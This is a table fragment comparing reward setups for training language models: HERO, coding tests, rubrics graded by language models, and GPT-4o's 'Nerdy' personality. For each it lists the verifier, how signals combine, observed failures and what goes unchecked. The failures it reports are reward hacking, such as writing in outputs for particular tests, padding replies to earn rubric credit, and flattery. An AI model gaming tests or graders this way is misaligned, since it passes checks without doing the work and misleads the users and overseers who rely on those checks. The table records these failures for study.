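| HERO (Tao and colleagues) | Code: final answer. Reward model: order among responses with the same verdict | Learned scores confined within verdicts | None reported for HERO; collapse with the reward model alone | Soundness of the reasoning, except through the reward model |
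| Coding tests and puzzles | Code: test results or labels | Checker alone | Lists in place of rules; outputs written in for particular tests | Whether the solution works in general; honesty |
| Rubrics graded by language models | Judge: every criterion | Weighted sum; grouped criteria in ProRubric | Credit for partial or implied content; much longer replies | Concision and errors the rubric did not anticipate |
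| GPT-4o and the Nerdy personality | Several reward signals, including user ratings; a separate reward for Nerdy's style | Undisclosed | Flattery; goblin metaphors | Sycophancy, as a separate norm; how often a word recurs across conversations |
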